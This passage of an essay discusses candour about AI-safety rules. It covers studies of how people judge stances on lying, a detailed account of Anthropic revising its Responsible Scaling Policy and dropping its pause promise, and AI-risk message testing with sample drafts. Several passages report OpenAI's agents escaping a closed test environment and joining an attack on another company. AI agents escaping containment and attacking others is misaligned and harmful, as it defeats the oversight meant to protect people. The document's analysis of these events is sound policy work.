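Even the permissive views give an AI company little help, because it can't expect to keep secrets. Suppose 200 employees know that a rule can be dropped, and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. Coxon's resignation showed how far one employee's account can spread, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let outside evaluators in.

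### Why people overstate how firm their rules are

Audiences create the strongest temptation to exaggerate. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) compares speakers who take an absolute position on lying with speakers who admit to a flexible one, in six studies with 3,545 people.

Few people really hold the absolute position that lying is never okay. Of 130 people questioned in Chicago parks, 8% held it. In a university laboratory, 10% of 154 people held it, but 29% would say publicly that they did if they wanted to win trust.

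In one experiment, 564 Americans read about a fictional politician from their own party. One group read a television interview in which he said it is never okay for a politician to lie, another read one in which he said it sometimes is, and a third read one in which lying didn't come up. Participants rated him on scales from 1 to 7 before and after learning that he had lied about where his campaign money came from.

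| Position on lying | Would vote for him: before | After the lie | Morality: before | After the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never okay | 4.80 | 3.05 | 4.92 | 2.79 |
| Sometimes okay | 2.41 | 1.86 | 2.54 | 1.96 |
| None stated | 4.72 | 3.24 | 4.65 | 2.94 |

The candidate who said "never" lost the most support when the lie was revealed, and participants thought he was the most hypocritical. But he still ended with much more support than the candidate whose words had matched his conduct. Huppert and colleagues' explanation is that people took the absolute statement as a sign that the speaker would usually be honest in future, even after they had caught him in a lie. Across ten of their studies, with 4,300 people, participants rated speakers with the flexible position 0.30 standard deviations lower on morality, a fairly small effect.

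Two further experiments tested trust with money at stake. Participants received a message from someone who stood to gain by lying to them, and could either rely on it or pay to check it. They already knew the sender's view of lying and whether the sender had lied in an earlier game.

| The other person's view | Relied on the message, first experiment (598 people) | Second experiment (596 people) |
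|---|---|---|
| Lying is never okay | 46% | 47% |
| Lying is rarely okay | 45% | 42% |
| Lying is sometimes okay | 29% | 31% |

Public officials seem to know this. In a survey by Huppert and colleagues, 138 local officials across the United States expected, on average, to keep more of their constituents' trust if the press caught them lying after they had said "never" than after they had said "sometimes".

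The results give a cynical lab leader less reason to call every safety rule absolute than they seem to. The politician who said nothing about lying did about as well as the one who said "never", both before and after the lie. "Rarely" also earned about as much trust as "never". Like a company that breaks a safety rule to beat a rival to market, some people in the second money experiment had lied for their own profit. Among them, participants rated only those who said "rarely" (2.89) as significantly more moral than those who said "sometimes" (2.39). Those who said "never" scored 2.62, which was not significantly higher than "sometimes".

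The studies are also about lying, which limits how far their findings apply to an AI company. Saying that lying is sometimes okay gives listeners a reason to doubt everything else the speaker says, while saying that a company may sometimes release a model before the tests are finished gives them a reason to doubt the company's caution but not its honesty. The lies were also fairly minor, like the lapses in Jordan and colleagues' studies of hypocrisy. The reaction may vary by country too, since American participants punished the hypocrites more than Indian participants did.

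Stating exceptions seems to make a speaker look somewhat worse. In a small pilot study, Huppert and colleagues found that people thought better of "sometimes okay" when the speaker limited it to preventing harm or to really exceptional circumstances, but still preferred a flat "never". Adding "except in really exceptional circumstances" to "never" did not improve the impression and sometimes hurt it. Participants saw only the statement, not what the speaker did later. A lab leader who names an exception may therefore make a slightly worse first impression than one who hides it, and should be prepared to accept that.

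### A candid statement in four parts

A speaker can use the language of rules honestly by stating the rule, the reason for it, the known exceptions and the speaker's actual estimate. A lab leader's version might be:

> We will not train a stronger model until outside testers confirm that people can shut down this one. We chose a fixed rule because we make money by moving fast, and we would find it too easy to talk ourselves into exceptions. The only exception is a direct order from the government, and we would announce that within a day. I think this model is 97% likely to pass. If I went by that number alone, I would start training today, because we lose customers by waiting and delay some useful medical research. I also think there is about a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone by 2036, and this rule removes only a small part of that risk.

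The wording and figures are invented. The rule comes first because listeners need to know what the company will do. A full version would also need an exit clause.

By giving this reason, the company admits that it keeps the rule because of the results it produces. Listeners might trust the company somewhat less for that, but the calculation concerns its own weakness, not whom it may sacrifice. Listeners will also know to worry if the company later argues that it has become wise enough to judge each case, because they will remember that it once said the opposite.

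A rule with a single narrow exception is closer to "we would rarely do this" than to "we would sometimes do this". "Unless circumstances change" would be a much worse exception, because it covers everything and makes a rule the speaker might drop sound like one they will keep. The speaker should list every exception they would really use, and no others. If the company would also start training early because a Chinese rival had taken the lead, leaving that out makes the rest of the statement misleading.

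Including the estimate supports the rule in this case, because it shows that the leader is waiting despite thinking the wait is probably unnecessary, as someone who keeps a rule would. People will most want to leave the estimate out, since it seems to undermine the rule. Including it also guards against a different kind of deception, in which a company announces a strict rule so that people will assume it has the danger under control.

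An advocate may be tempted to hide a low estimate instead of a high one. A candid advocate could say: "I oppose training any stronger model until there is a treaty, because every exception so far has become standard practice. I would accept a model trained only for safety research under government supervision. My estimate of extinction is 3%, which is lower than many of my supporters think, and I'd take the same position at 1%." This will disappoint some supporters, but opponents won't be able to embarrass the advocate by discovering the figure later.

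A researcher's rule may be about money: "I don't accept funding from AI companies. I doubt it would change my results, but you can't check that and I might be wrong. I do accept free access to their models, because I can't study them otherwise." The estimate behind this rule is the researcher's view of their own bias, and putting a number on it wouldn't make it clearer.

### If the audience learned everything

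A speaker can test a draft by imagining that someone publishes every email, meeting note and private conversation about the rule. If people's trust would collapse, the draft probably hides something they were relying on.

If the company's records became public and it had kept its rule, people would learn that some staff wanted to break the rule, that the numbers supported them, and that the company refused. Many people would trust the company more after reading that. If the company had been willing to drop the rule, they might find a memo calculating how much revenue would justify an early release. A rule that existed only for show would fail at once, because the records would contain no decision it had affected. The surgeon in de Lazari-Radek and Singer's example fails too, since few people would have surgery in a hospital where they knew this could happen.

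The question has to be whether people would have good reason to keep trusting the speaker, not just whether they would. The politician who said "never" kept more support after his lie than the candid one did, so a deceiver could pass a test based only on popularity. Participants had learned about one lie, but not that he had picked the word "never" because it polled well, which is the kind of fact the test is meant to reveal.

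An audience might also make the opposite mistake and turn against an honest company merely because people dislike hearing that a rule rests on a comparison of harms. In that case the company's reason is unpopular but not dishonest, and the company should state it and accept the loss of support. Hiding the reason because people would object to it is what Williams complained about.

A company can pass the test without publishing everything. It can withhold the details of how its model failed a biological weapons evaluation, because they would help an attacker and wouldn't change what the public expects the company to do. It should say that it is withholding them and why. But if it withholds the fact that the model failed, people will misjudge the danger.

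### Blunt speech and restraint

A speaker who is candid about a rule must still decide how plainly and how often to talk about the danger behind it. In his 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares argues that more people, including those who work in policy, should say what they actually believe about the danger, loudly and often. Listeners take their cue from the speaker's manner, so they are more likely to see extinction as a serious and obvious problem if the speaker treats it as one than if the speaker seems embarrassed to mention it.

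Soares's evidence comes largely from his own experience of such conversations, and people who agree to talk to him about AI may be unusually receptive. The polls also give little sign that Coxon's and Hubinger's plain words changed many minds.

The case for restraint, like Lambert's complaint about the September episode, is that blunt warnings can end conversations that milder ones would keep open. An official who might support mandatory testing could stop listening at the word "extinction". Researchers may also lose access or influence that they were using well. These fears are reasonable, and a speaker who has only ten minutes with a minister has to choose a subject.

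Choosing what to discuss is different from giving a false impression, though. An advocate can spend the whole meeting on a testing law without mentioning extinction. But if the minister asks how bad things could get, an advocate who believes there is a 30% chance that everyone dies shouldn't answer "there could be serious disruption". That answer also fails Christiano's test, because a minister who knew that the advocate lowers risk estimates to suit the listener would discount everything else the advocate had said.

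Restraint is harder to defend in lab leaders. The public can't ask about an estimate it doesn't know exists, so Singer's policy of explaining only when asked isn't enough for people imposing the risk. Listeners who believe Coxon's account of how executives talk in private may also assume that a mild public statement hides a worse private view, even when the speaker is sincere.

People who speak bluntly can be tempted to sound more certain than they are. "Everyone will die if we build this" is candid from someone who believes it, but someone who puts the chance at 30% would mislead people as much by saying it as by saying "there are some risks." Soares advises people to say what they believe, which for most people who worry about AI includes a good deal of doubt.

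## Changing or withdrawing a commitment

A company can make a promise sincerely and later decide that keeping it would do harm. Anthropic decided this about the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which explains how it manages catastrophic risks from its models. In 2023 it promised to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, and in February 2026 it dropped that promise. Critics accused the company of breaking its word, while Anthropic replied that it had always meant to revise the policy, and the policy's text contains support for both positions.

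### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* reproduces the announcement, which described a series of "technical and organizational protocols". These were if-then commitments, and Anthropic called each set of required safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It committed to pause training or delay releases if it could build stronger models faster than it could protect them.

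Under the 2023 text, Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which now elects most of the board. The company expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a new level.

Anthropic's policy also had an exit clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company could at first loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, made the clause much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would have to press the US government to regulate.

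Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic put an exit clause in a footnote, which, as Williams and Freund point out, made every promise in the policy conditional in principle. Anyone who read only the summary would have thought the commitment was unconditional.

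Anthropic had loosened smaller promises before, while keeping its promise to pause. In the dated revision record on its website, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a round of tests three days late and then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it decided that the ASL-3 security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders. ASL-3 is mainly for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

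### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Anthropic kept its existing protections and changed what it promised about future models.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if it can't keep risks acceptable | Anthropic promises a delay only in two situations that depend on its rivals |
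| Safeguards for much stronger models | Anthropic must have them | Anthropic recommends the strictest ones to the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must show that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No such threshold |
| Safety goals | Part of the required safeguards | A public "roadmap" of goals, which Anthropic grades itself on |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

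In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would endanger people anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Their approval is a useful check on that argument, though neither body is independent in the way a regulator would be.

An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to pause. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to delay until its own precautions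 are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

Neither promise to delay applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for. The second promise also requires good evidence about every serious competitor. Suppose there are four, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to show that its precautions are strong. The chance that all four can is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either promise applies.

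As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and promises to raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### The versions since February

Anthropic put five versions into effect from 24 February to 8 July 2026, after only four in the previous 29 months. Version 3.1, effective 2 April, added that the company might pause even where the appendix didn't require it, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This clarified the company's intentions but created no new duty, since nothing in version 3.0 had stopped it from pausing. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 revised a threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

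Anthropic reduced one of its February promises in version 3.4, the current text, which has been in force since 8 July. It had said it would share complete Risk Reports with all staff who have regular security clearance, and it now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic said the reason was that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 3.1 the company would cross it if progress was twice as fast as it would have been without much help from AI. In version 3.4 progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace Anthropic had seen without that help. In Anthropic's example, progress without AI's help multiplies a measure of effective computing power by nine each year, so doubling the pace would fit two years' growth into one and multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

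Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. This is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic added a second condition to make the threshold harder to reach and so avoid the consequences. Zinner found the news in an amended prospectus and could find no separate announcement two days later.

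The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause if it reached the nearest equivalent threshold without the required safeguards. The new policy lets it continue training but requires it to pursue its own plans, such as ambitious security research and detailed logs of its AI development. The two policies define their thresholds differently, and Anthropic might have had the safeguards ready in time. Still, the promise to pause might have started to restrict the company less than nine months after it dropped that promise.

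Within three weeks of that filing, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to develop new protections, and that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic delayed the model without having promised to, but outsiders don't know what would satisfy Amodei, so they can't say in advance when he should extend the delay.

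### Why Anthropic changed its mind

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for changing the policy. The first was that nobody could tell exactly when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but neither those results nor a long laboratory trial the company supported settled how large the risk was. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

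The threshold for AI research was just as hard to apply. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed this threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's unredacted August report that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, slightly below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it.

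The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments moved slowly and gave more attention to competitiveness and growth. The third reason was that the company doubted it could provide the strictest safeguards alone. The research institute RAND has written that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible", and would probably need help from national security agencies.

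Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that gives his own views, he argues more broadly against rigid promises. If declaring a dangerous capability would force a company to stop work for years, its staff have a strong incentive to find reasons not to declare it. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the required protections by then without a long pause. He expected that a company pausing alone would look alarmist and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money.

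Karnofsky still credits the old policy with making Anthropic much better at stopping people from tricking its models into helping with weapons, because many busy teams had to cooperate to meet a published standard. He concludes that a goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025 and describes the process as long and laborious. He wants people to judge such changes on their merits, without assuming that loosening a promise is bad in itself.

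Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind its rivals. It could keep the promise and use the exit clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, as it did. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise that a company won't follow in practice. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

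### Why critics think it broke its word

Oliver Habryka, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy was binding. He had been asking about an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, and they replied that the policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment he should hold them to. He argues that if Anthropic had meant to keep the policy only while others adopted similar ones, it could have written that. In his view, a company that can change its commitment to pause at any time hasn't committed to pausing.

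Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the policy's rewrite as a matter of trust. He writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous, and notes that Karnofsky, who now calls the old approach a mistake, was not at the company when it made them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will cause human extinction, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to remember that he had called it empty. One reader of Mowshowitz's post fairly asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance.

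Some critics add that people relied on the policy when they chose jobs. Karnofsky thinks this is probably partly true, but he has seen few details about who promised what or who made important decisions because of the policy. An employee who took a job because of the policy has little reason to say so publicly, so the lack of details doesn't show that few people relied on it.

Anthropic's own introduction to version 3.0 weakens the defence that the promise was always conditional. It describes the old policy as a commitment to make the company's models acceptably safe "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description matches how the critics had read the policy, and it doesn't fit the footnote about rivals. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

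Unclear thresholds are also a better reason for changing the "if" half of a promise than for removing the "then" half. Karnofsky's 2024 proposal of a buffer already dealt with unclear thresholds, and Anthropic did something similar when it activated ASL-3 as a precaution. The harder problem was that Anthropic thought it could not achieve the later safeguards alone. But METR had anticipated in 2023 that careful companies might fall behind careless ones, and suggested that a company in that position could use an exit clause if it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic avoided making that statement by rewriting its policy first. If it thought its models posed a high risk, it would still have to acknowledge this in a Risk Report.

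Anthropic's strongest point is that it probably would not have paused, so admitting this gave the public a more accurate picture. The critics' strongest point is that a commitment is useful only if it holds after its author changes their mind. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was not using its exit clause. It withdrew the promise because it no longer thought keeping it would be wise, and the amendment procedure let it do so. The old policy was therefore a much weaker commitment to pause than it appeared. It still had some value, because the company had to spend a year changing it and damaged its reputation by doing so.

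Williams and Freund also worry that some of the eleven other companies with frameworks like Anthropic's may now weaken their promises without publishing more in return. They think Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also argue that if no company can solve the problem alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

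### How people judge a change of mind

In *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (2017), Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt report 15 experiments, with more than 5,500 participants, on how audiences react when leaders abandon a position. Participants thought leaders who had defended their old position on moral grounds were more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had defended it on practical grounds. They reacted most strongly when they disagreed with the new position, but the effect remained among those who fully agreed with it.

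Kreps and colleagues found some evidence that leaders could reduce the damage by describing a personal experience that had transformed their view, or by blaming outside circumstances without admitting to a change of opinion.

Jacob Teeny, Joseph Lanzalotta and Richard Petty offer an explanation for the main result in *Understanding the Magnitude of Hypocrisy in Moral Contradictions*. People expect others to hold moral views strongly, so they are more surprised when someone contradicts one, and the surprise makes the person seem more hypocritical.

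Inconsistency alone doesn't always bring condemnation. *From Inconsistency to Hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) reviews the research and proposes that people condemn inconsistency only if they notice a large gap between someone's words and deeds and think the person is claiming undeserved moral credit. Someone who fails to keep a promise but never gained anything from it may face little condemnation.

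These findings suggest that many people who knew about the RSP would see the rewrite as hypocritical, including some who agreed with it. Anthropic had presented the policy as a refusal to risk catastrophe, which sounds like a moral position, and had gained credit for it with recruits and policymakers. The reaction should be strongest among those who thought the promise was unconditional, because they were the most surprised. Williams and Freund had expected less of the promise and were less troubled by the change than others.

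The company's explanation should have helped somewhat, because it mostly blamed circumstances such as competition, slow governments and immature tests. Karnofsky's explanation was riskier but more candid. He wrote that the revision was mainly about correcting flaws in the design, and that promises to pause alone had never been a good idea. Kreps and colleagues' results suggest that such an admission of error is harder to forgive. Still, a speaker who would have broken the promise anyway should not blame circumstances.

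Like the politician who said "never" in Huppert and colleagues' experiment, Anthropic may still have more trust than if it had made a looser promise. That doesn't contradict Kreps and colleagues, who compared moral reasons with practical ones, not firm promises with loose ones.

All these studies concern individuals, and most participants had never relied on the promise themselves. Nobody appears to have measured whether the rewrite changed how much the public, policymakers or Anthropic's own staff trust the company. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in AI leaders, but that poll came seven months later and covers every company. Most of the respondents had probably never heard of the RSP.

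### Six steps for changing a commitment

A speaker who must change a promise can still treat people fairly by making the change predictable, visible and open to objection. The steps below follow from the dispute and from research on hypocrisy, though no experiment has tested them together. Anthropic took some of these steps.

1. **State at the outset how the commitment can change.** Anthropic did this in 2023 by naming who could amend the policy, but it set no notice period. Under version 3.4, it still only has to publish a change by the day the change takes effect. A company that can withdraw a promise on the day it wants to break it has not really bound itself for even one day. With 90 days' notice, people could rely on the promise for at least the next 90 days. The notice period has to protect itself too, or the company could shorten it first. A suitable clause would be: "We will publish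 any change to this policy, including this sentence, 90 days before it takes effect." Karnofsky's year of effort suggests that changing the RSP was slow in practice, but outsiders couldn't see that happening or count on it.

2. **Give notice before the trigger is reached.** A company looks less self-serving if it changes a rule before it knows what the rule will cost, and people have time to object. Anthropic acted before it had declared any of the higher thresholds crossed, which was much better than waiting until afterwards. But version 3.0 took effect on the day the company announced it. Only two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the next threshold for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Karnofsky thinks that keeping the old policy until the exit clause applied might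 also have been reasonable, though he leaned against it.

3. **Name what you dropped.** The announcement explains Anthropic's reasons at length but doesn't mention pausing. The company had promised to record differences between versions in its changelog, yet the entry for version 3.0 only calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement. Williams and Freund had to work out the list, and they found that nuclear and radiological risks had disappeared without explanation. Karnofsky was clearer in his personal post, where he called the move away from pausing the biggest change. Anthropic has since improved. It explained five changes in the log for version 3.4, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the last report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording and deadline of old goals,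 so readers can check whether the company met a goal or made it easier.

4. **Acknowledge who relied on it.** Employees may have taken jobs because of the promise, and lawmakers in California and New York drew on policies like the RSP when they wrote rules for AI companies. Anthropic listed this influence among the policy's successes but said nothing in its announcement to people who had counted on the pause. Karnofsky accepted responsibility for the misleading impression on the company's behalf, but in a post that he said did not speak for it. An acknowledgement means more if it costs something. Effron and Miller (2015), in *Do as I Say, Not as I've Done*, found that people who warned others against a misdeed seemed less hypocritical if they had suffered for committing it themselves. A company could, for example, let staff who had joined because of a promise leave without losing shares that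 they had not yet fully earned.

5. **Let an outsider comment before the change takes effect.** Karnofsky received private feedback on drafts, but Anthropic published no independent assessment alongside version 3.0, and the GovAI analysis came afterwards. The trust's newer powers cover outside reviews of Risk Reports and not changes to the policy itself, on which the board only has to consult it. A notice period would make this step easy, because METR or GovAI could publish a review while the company could still change its mind.

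6. **Say what still binds.** Anthropic did this best. It put its own plans in one column and its recommendations for the industry in another, and wrote that its roadmap goals were "not hard commitments". Readers could see that it still promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections and publish regular Risk Reports. Williams and Freund nevertheless couldn't tell whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to keep one of these remaining promises.

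Amodei writes that he hopes to formalise Anthropic's recent voluntary steps over time, so for now the company could withdraw most of them without breaking a promise. Headlines about the November delay differed on whether Anthropic had delayed a model's release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) or its training (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

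Nolan also reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always react badly to a short delay. Anthropic could make this delay more informative by publishing, before January, which test results would make it wait longer.

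## Drafting a statement and testing it

Researchers and campaigners have tested many messages about AI risk, mostly to find out which ones worry people or move them to act. None of the main tests measured whether people trusted the speaker, but the results can still help a speaker decide what to say first and which arguments to leave out.

### What tests of AI risk messages have found

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four random messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children.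 Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show how well any of them works on its own. One theme would have come last even if all six had made people much more eager to act. Each theme also had only three messages, a small sample of what someone could say about it. One message about a chatbot therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. Without it, people would have picked the theme's messages as best about as often as worst.

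Two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Seismic had already found in a survey that the public ranked existential risk below job losses and damage to relationships, so it expected this result, and an independent test would be useful.

A British trial comes close to that. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 experiment by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. The group randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers the whole sample, so it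 doesn't show which text persuaded them. The post is a second-hand account and gets one of Trippenbach and colleagues' arguments wrong, so its figures call for some caution. In both tests, extinction was a poor way to get people to act, but the results for jobs differed.

A message can fail to mobilise people without doing damage. Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in which 10,800 people read different news headlines. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them much more.

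People's response to a warning may depend as much on who gives it as on the danger it describes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about each moment of a script. The July script said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

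This is the most useful of the tests for anyone writing a speech, but it is weak evidence. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, for example by adding an admission in August that the danger sounds like science fiction. It did not assign people to scripts at random, and it does not give a sample size or name a client. Conservatives may have distrusted the three leaders or found their claims far-fetched, and the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

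Expert opinion also did badly in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A commenter on the post suggested this was because the argument mentioned experts who gave extinction a 5% chance, while participants had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. An expert's estimate may therefore reassure people whose own estimate was higher.

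One of the eleven arguments in the poll was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, so a speaker should not rely much on test audiences who call a message compelling. The ranking of the other arguments is also uncertain. With about 45 people per argument, the poll had a good chance of detecting a difference between two arguments only if their ratings differed by at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which is a lot for a paragraph of text.

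Much larger changes appeared at a public event. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to Harvard in March to hear Nate Soares discuss his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and then took questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies could proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

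These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they answered the same questions again right after hearing Soares, who is also an author of the study. The study had no comparison group. Wilson also reports in *Effective AI Outreach* that short explanations raised concern about AI and support for regulation, but that pilot had only 100 people.

| Test | Where the message came from | What people were asked |
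|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Unattributed sentences | Which message would make them act |
| *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* | Texts about different harms | How willing they were to act |
| Hoes and Gilardi | News headlines | How concerned they were |
| Engagious | A script, which in July cited company leaders | How they reacted to each part |
| AI Impacts | Written arguments | How likely catastrophe was, and how compelling the argument was |
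| Kestin and Soares | Soares in person | How likely catastrophe was, how sure they were, and whether it should be a priority |

The Harvard participants were the only ones who heard an identifiable speaker make his own case, and they weren't asked what they thought of him. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in Seismic's survey in five countries, 42% of people thought AI developers in general did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. But those people answered without first hearing a developer speak.

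Leaving out counterarguments might make a speaker more persuasive but less trusted, and a test that measured only concern would record this as an improvement. In AI Impacts' first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. But *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026), the published plan for a large American experiment, cites a study in which people credited scientists with more expertise when they presented both sides. At Harvard, estimates rose although Kestin had raised objections, perhaps because Soares could answer them. A speaker who mentions an objection should probably answer it.

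Testing messages can make people suspicious. The AI researcher Andrew Ng writes in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. His complaint is fair when a group adopts a concern because it polls well, but much less fair when a speaker has several sincere concerns and uses a test to choose which to mention first.

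### Three drafts

In the following drafts, each speaker keeps the same belief about the danger and adds a promise that suits their role. The wording, dates and figures are invented, apart from the July incident. An advocate might begin with this:

> There is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone by 2040. That's 1.6 billion expected deaths, so nothing else you could work on matters as much.

The advocate could say this instead:

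> In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on another company. That break-in wasn't a catastrophe, but my own guess is that far more capable AI has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone by 2040. I want a law that makes companies report every escape. Until we have one, my group will publish a list on the first of each month of the escapes we know about, including the harmless ones. If a company shows us that an entry is wrong, we'll correct it within a week.

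The new draft drops the expected deaths, which added no information to the "20%" and implied that listeners' own causes were unimportant. It starts with something that happened, as the August focus groups suggest. It asks for one specific law, because Engagious found conservatives more open to particular measures than to "more regulation". Anyone can check on the first of the month whether the list has appeared.

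The advocate now has to defend the step from a break-in to extinction, and a listener may accept that a break-in could happen but laugh at the idea of extinction. The list takes staff time, opponents will quote its harmless entries, and a few months without new entries would make the law seem less urgent. The group should still publish the full list, because leaving out harmless escapes would mislead people about how dangerous escapes usually are. The advocate would perhaps win more support by talking about jobs, and can do so honestly if they care about them too.

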